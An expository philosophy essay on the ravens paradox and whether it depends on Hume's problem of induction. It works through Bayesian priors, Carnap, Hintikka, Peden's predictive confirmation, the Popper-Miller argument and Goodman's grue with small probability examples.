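The argument applies directly to H. A thousand black ravens do not entail that the next raven is black. Arguing that it will be black because new ravens have always matched the earlier ones relies on the inference in question.

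Henderson describes a reply on which logic cannot prove that the next loaf will nourish anyone, but can perhaps prove that this is likely. The example of a small population of ravens shows what such a proof would need.

### Ten ravens

An observation can help H by removing a possible counterexample or by giving a reason to expect that unseen ravens are black. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by John Earman and Wesley Salmon, describes the first kind of help when it grants that a piece of white chalk can confirm H. The chalk "exhausts part of the content" of the hypothesis, since it is one thing that might have been a non-black raven and isn't.

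Suppose there are exactly ten ravens, each black or white, and someone examines them one at a time in random order. One could treat each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin. H then has a probability of 1/1024. If the first raven is black, only nine tosses remain and the probability of H doubles to 1/512, but the next raven still has an even chance of being black.

Another opinion is that every number of black ravens from 0 to 10 is equally likely, like the numbers of white counters in Broad's bag. H then starts at 1/11, and observing a black raven doubles it to 2/11. A black raven is more likely to turn up in a population with many black ravens, so the observation makes those populations more probable too, and the probability that the next raven is black is 2/3.

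| Ravens seen, all black | P(H), separate tosses | Next raven black | P(H), equally likely totals | Next raven black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1024 | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/512 | 1/2 | 2/11 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 6/11 | 6/7 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10/11 | 10/11 |

The first black raven doubles the probability of H in both cases, because H entails that the raven is black and the chance of a black one was 1/2. The cases differ in the probability that the other nine are all black. With separate tosses, that probability is 1/512 before and after the observation, so the black raven has only removed a possible counterexample. With equally likely totals, it rises from 1/10 to 2/11.

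Earman and Salmon describe a third kind of opinion, which leads people to expect the opposite of what they have seen. Suppose there are three ravens. "All black" and "all white" each have probability 1/20, and each of the six mixed arrangements has probability 3/20. If the first raven is black, the probability of H again doubles, from 1/20 to 1/10, but the probability that the next raven is black falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

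The rules of probability allow all three opinions, so the inductive part of the reasoning comes from the prior. Any proof that the next raven is probably black would therefore have to include a reason for choosing the prior.

Impartiality gives us no reason to prefer one prior to the other. Separate tosses make the 1,024 arrangements of colours equally likely, and the other prior makes the eleven totals equally likely, so both could be called impartial. Carnap preferred to treat the totals as equally likely, because if the arrangements are equally likely, we can learn nothing about unobserved cases from observed ones. Hume could reply that this assumes we ought to learn from observed cases.

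The two priors also bear on another question of Hume's, which is how people draw from a hundred instances a conclusion that they would not draw from one, when the hundred do not differ from the one. With equally likely totals, the probability that the next raven is black rises from 2/3 to 10/11 as more black ravens are observed. With separate tosses, a hundred black ravens would make the next one no more likely to be black than a single black raven would.

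### When there are too many ravens

Treating the totals as equally likely lets people learn about the next raven, but it gives H a low probability when the population is large. With N ravens, the prior probability of H is 1/(N + 1). If there are a million ravens and the first thousand are black, the probability that the next is black is about 0.999, but the probability of H is only about 0.001.

As N grows without limit, the prior probability of H shrinks to zero. No evidence can then raise it, because updating multiplies the prior by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out that someone with this prior who had seen a million ravens, all black, would still be certain that not all ravens are black. Carnap's own systems also give H a prior probability of zero when the universe contains infinitely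 many things.

Popper claimed in 1959 that every universal law has a probability of zero in an infinite universe. Earman and Salmon show that his argument depends on treating a law's instances as independent, like separate coin tosses. A fair coin tossed endlessly has zero probability of landing heads every time, but people need not think of ravens that way. Earman and Salmon add that someone who gives H a probability of zero must be certain that a non-black raven exists, which is a strange position for a sceptic.

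Carnap accepted the result for infinite universes but argued that it did little harm. An engineer who relies on a law to build a bridge needs it to hold for that bridge, not for every bridge in every galaxy. Carnap therefore looked at the probability that the next F is G, which he called the qualified-instance confirmation of the law. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a similar retreat, to the "soft" hypothesis that nearly all ravens are black. Under the same even prior, observing 300 ravens, all of them black, gives a probability of about 0.95 that more than 99% of ravens are black. Both retreats remove the paradox in an unwelcome way, because they accept that nothing can confirm H, whether a fire truck or a black raven.

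The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka changed the prior instead. In the 1960s he proposed assigning probabilities first to lists of the kinds of thing that exist, then to how common each kind is. The four classes of object in the ravens paradox allow fifteen non-empty lists. Seven of them omit non-black ravens, so if the lists are equally probable, H starts with a probability of 7/15 however many objects there are. If people keep seeing all three other kinds of object but no non-black ravens, the probability of H approaches 1.

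Hintikka's system restores support for universal hypotheses, but it also restores the paradox. In its simplest version, all mixtures of the listed kinds are equally probable. Suppose someone has seen twelve objects, all of permitted kinds and at least one of each. Only two lists remain possible, one with non-black ravens and one without. The next permitted object then favours H by a likelihood ratio of 16/15, whether it is a black raven, a lump of coal or a red fire truck.

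The two kinds of help are connected in a large enough population. Earman and Salmon reproduce a proof by the British scientist Harold Jeffreys that if H has any prior probability above zero, and the supply of ravens is endless, then a long enough run of black ravens must bring the probability that the next one is black close to 1. Observing a black raven divides the probability of H by the prior probability that this raven would be black. If the divisor stayed at 0.9, repeated division would eventually push the probability of H above 1, which is impossible. So anyone who gives H a prior probability above zero in an endless population is committed to learning from experience.

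### Two senses of "confirms"

Peden answers the paradox using the difference between the two kinds of help. Peden argues that when people say something confirms "all X are Y", they normally suggest both that the evidence makes the generalisation more probable and that it makes an unknown X more likely to be Y. Peden uses the term *predictive confirmation* for evidence that does both. Probabilistic theories of confirmation usually require only the first.

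Ten tosses of a coin known to be fair show the difference. If the first five land heads, the probability that all ten do rises from 1/1024 to 1/32, but the sixth toss still has an even chance of landing heads. The five heads therefore confirm the generalisation without confirming it predictively. The figures are the same as for the ravens with separate tosses.

A generalisation can also become more probable because it is unlikely to be tested. Peden's example involves the Elephant's Foot, a lethally radioactive mass left by the Chernobyl disaster. Evidence that nobody would go near it in 2019 made it more probable that everyone who slept there unprotected that year would live another ten years, but gave no reason to expect that a person who did sleep there would survive.

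Peden holds that a white shoe can likewise confirm H in the theorists' sense but not in the predictive sense, so each side in the dispute is right about the sense it has in mind. The equivalence condition holds for the theorists' sense but fails for the predictive sense, because H and its contrapositive suggest different predictions.

Peden illustrates this with two lottery balls, where H is "all the small balls are green". Drawing a first ball that is neither small nor green raises the probability of H from about 0.72 to 0.75, but lowers the probability that the other ball is green, given that it is small, to 0.5. Peden gives the starting figure as 0.56, but that is the probability that the ball is both small and green. The conditional probability starts at about 0.82, so the fall is larger than Peden thought.

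The same slip affects Peden's claim that this ball predictively confirms the contrapositive. On the stated probabilities, the chance that a non-green ball is not small is 0.5 before and after the draw. The equivalence condition still fails, because if the first ball is small and green, the chance that a small ball is green rises from 0.82 to 0.94, while the chance that a non-green ball is not small stays at 0.5.

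Whether the distinction explains what people think about the fire truck depends on their background beliefs. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, the truck does confirm H predictively. In the earlier world of 10,000 objects, half the ravens are black if H is false, so when H has a probability of 0.5, a raven has a probability of 0.75 of being black. Drawing the truck raises the probability of H to 0.50014, and therefore raises the probability that a raven is black to 0.75007. A Bayesian who makes these assumptions could only say that the predictive support is tiny, which is the explanation Peden hoped to replace. The distinction works better for someone who thinks the colours of trucks and ravens are unrelated, because for that person the truck could support H only by ruling out one object that might have been a non-black raven.

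Peden concludes that the paradox reveals no problem with induction, and criticises Popper and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend for using it to ridicule inductive reasoning. But predictive confirmation also depends on the prior. Someone who treats ravens' colours as independent, like separate coin tosses, gets no predictive confirmation from black ravens either. On Peden's account, then, the intuitive difference between the raven and the truck exists only for people who already treat some ravens as a guide to others.

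### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper thought that nobody should treat ravens in this way, and he had been producing arguments against induction for fifty years when he and his colleague David Miller published a very short one. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, remarked that it struck them both as pretty. They allowed that evidence can make a universal hypothesis more probable, and set out to show that none of the increase is inductive. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, gives a clear account of the reasoning, where E is any piece of evidence:

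1. H is logically equivalent to two sentences taken together, "H or E" and "H or not E".
2. "H or E" follows from E. Popper and Miller took "H or not E" to be the part of H that goes beyond E.
3. The rise in the probability of H is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of these two sentences.
4. E raises the probability of "H or E" to 1 and lowers that of "H or not E", unless E was already certain or makes H certain.

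Popper and Miller concluded that evidence supports only the part of a hypothesis that it entails and counts against the rest. In their words, "all probabilistic support is purely deductive".

The example of ten ravens, with each possible number of black ravens equally likely, shows this effect. Let E be "the first raven examined is black". H entails E, so "H or E" is equivalent to E, and observing E raises its probability from 11/22 to 1. "H or not E" is true if all ten ravens are black or the first one is white, and its probability falls from 13/22 to 4/22. The rise of 11/22 minus the fall of 9/22 is 2/22, which is the increase in the probability of H from 1/11 to 2/11.

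If this were right, the paradox would be less troubling, because a black raven would be no better evidence about unseen ravens than a truck is. But Popper and Miller chose an odd sentence to represent what goes beyond the evidence. "Either all ten are black or the first one is white" is partly about the first raven, and its probability falls because the observation rules out one of the two ways it could be true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that the part of H that goes beyond the evidence is the claim that the *remaining* ravens are black. The probability of that claim rose from 1/10 to 2/11 with equally likely totals and stayed at 1/512 with separate tosses. Popper and Miller's sentence becomes less probable in both cases, so the drop doesn't distinguish a person who learns from experience from one who doesn't.

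Other critics accepted the division but rejected the conclusion. Eells compared two people who assign different probabilities to the same hypothesis and evidence. When they learn E, the probability of "H or E" rises from 0.7 to 1 for the first person and from 0.9 to 1 for the second. The probability of "H or not E" falls by 0.2 for both, so the evidence supports H for the first person and counts against it for the second. The logical relations between the sentences are the same for both people, so logic alone cannot explain the difference. Eells concluded that the support evidence gives to something it entails need not be purely deductive, because the amount of support depends on how probable that thing was beforehand.

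The philosopher Donald Gillies defended the argument by identifying the change in the probability of "H or E" with deductive support. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* repeats Townsend's objection that evidence would then deductively support even hypotheses it contradicts. For example, the report of a white raven refutes H, "all ravens are black", but it entails "either all ravens are black or this raven is white", so it would deductively support H.

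*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that the theorem is an example of a familiar fact about probability, that Hempel's consequence condition fails for probabilistic support. Evidence E can make H more probable while making "H or not E", which follows from H, less probable.

### Grue

Goodman thought that Hume's question about justification had drawn attention away from the question of which inferences people should draw from their observations. In his "new riddle of induction" of 1955, a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. Suppose the date is tomorrow. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. By Nicod's condition, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two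 hypotheses imply different colours for every emerald first examined after today.

The emeralds also confirm both hypotheses under Hempel's satisfaction criterion. Sprenger notes that for any generalisation that observations confirm under this criterion, we can construct a rival that the same observations confirm and that makes opposite predictions about every new case.

Goodman argued that we can't exclude "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen if not", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Hempel had defended "non-black" against Whiteley in much the same way.

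The ten ravens show why probability alone does not help. Call a raven "blite" if it is black and among the first five that someone examines, or white and among the last five. After five black ravens, H, that all ten are black, and its rival, that all ten are blite, both fit everything seen. If every total of black ravens from zero to ten was equally likely at the start, H has risen from 1/11 to 6/11 and its rival from 1/2772 to 1/462. The five ravens have multiplied both probabilities by six, so H is still far more probable than its rival because it was far more probable at the start.

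But the prior could just as well have been uniform over the number of *blite* ravens. The rival hypothesis would then have reached a probability of 6/11, and the sixth raven would be white with a probability of 6/7. Treating every total of black ravens as equally likely makes sense only if one has already decided that "black" is the property to count.

Sprenger describes the usual Bayesian answer that both hypotheses gain support but "all emeralds are green" is more plausible to begin with. This is sensible, but that initial plausibility comes from outside the theory, since the rules for revising probabilities do not determine the starting ones. Popper tried to draw a contradiction from Jeffreys's proof, because it applies equally to "green" and "grue", and both cannot be safe predictions for the same emerald. Earman and Salmon answer that the proof shows only that the probabilities will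 *eventually* approach 1. Once people examine emeralds after the date, they will refute at least one of the two hypotheses.

Goodman's own solution was to judge whether a property is projectible mainly by how people have used the word for it in past predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions that came true, and hardly anyone has used "grue" in any.

### The case for dependence

Under Nicod's condition, an object that is both F and G supports the claim that all Fs are G, including those that nobody has seen. Hume argued that nobody could justify this step from observed to unobserved cases, so his argument applies to the condition. Goodman's argument also applies, since the condition treats "green" and "grue" alike.

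Without inductive assumptions, an observation can support a universal hypothesis only by ruling out a possible counterexample. In the toymaker's case, a black raven and a white dove in the first box supported the hypothesis equally, and neither gave any information about the second box. This need not seem paradoxical, since a detective also makes some progress by crossing any name off a list of suspects. On this view, the paradox arises when someone hears that the dove "supports" the hypothesis and takes this as inductive support, meaning evidence about ravens elsewhere, although the dove has only ruled out one possible counterexample.

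The dispute among Bayesians also suggests that the paradox depends on the problem of induction. Whether the truck slightly supports H, gives it no support, or counts against it depended on whether the number of non-black things varies with the colour of ravens. Probability theory doesn't settle that, just as it didn't settle whether the next of ten ravens would be black. In both cases a person needs an opinion about how observed things are related to unobserved ones, and Hume argued that no such opinion can be justified without circularity.

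Popper held the most complete version of this view. If induction is a myth, as he argued, then the support that Nicod's condition describes does not exist, and the derivation of the paradox fails at its first step.

### The case against

The derivation includes no claim about unobserved cases. It concerns one object and two equivalent sentences, and it works as well for two boxes as for an infinite universe. The toymaker's customer can reject induction entirely and still find that a white dove raises the probability that every raven in the boxes is black. Hume's argument therefore cannot be the source of the paradoxical conclusion.

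Giving up induction does not avoid the conclusion either. Popper replaced inductive support with survival of serious tests, but picking a non-black thing and checking whether it is a raven is a test that H could fail. If the thing is a fire truck, H has survived. So someone who follows Popper still has to say that a truck can count in favour of H, at least when they find it this way.

The strongest reason to separate the two problems is that solving Hume's problem would not settle what a fire truck shows about ravens. Suppose someone proved the Uniformity Principle, that unseen things resemble seen ones. Since observed ravens have been black, we could expect unseen ravens to be black. We could also expect unseen non-black things to be non-ravens, since observed ones have been, and that is equivalent to H. The truck would therefore still be evidence about ravens, even with Hume's problem solved.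 The principle would also let us expect unseen emeralds to be both green and grue, so it is no use until someone specifies *in which respects* unseen things resemble seen ones.

According to Sprenger, Hempel distinguished Hume's problem of justifying induction from the problem of finding its rules, and thought the second at least as important. The paradox belongs to the second, as a test for any set of rules. Goodman went further and denied that much was left of the first. He thought that we justify a rule of induction by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it fits the rules, adjusting each to the other. On this view, the ravens and the emeralds are both cases in which a simple rule allows inferences that people will not accept.

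Quine linked the two cases by tracing both to properties that do not mark out natural kinds. He also responded to Hume by arguing that natural selection had given people a sense of similarity that suits the world they live in. Quine knew that this argument relies on experience. His treatment of the ravens does not depend on it, because non-black things could be too varied to support generalisations even if he was wrong about evolution.

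Most Bayesians build their inductive assumptions into the prior and leave Hume's problem unanswered. They can still say exactly how much a red fire truck supports "all ravens are black" for a person with given opinions. Hintikka's prior shows that the paradox is separate from the problem of induction. It allows people to learn from experience and become nearly certain of universal laws, which is most of what anyone could ask of a solution to Hume's problem. Yet under this prior, a red fire truck supports the hypothesis as much as a black raven does.

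The arguments for dependence explain the objection to the truck better than they explain the derivation. People who say that a fire truck is no evidence about ravens are themselves generalising, because they believe that the colours of trucks have nothing to do with the colours of birds they have never seen. They learned this from experience, so Hume's question about bread applies to it as well.
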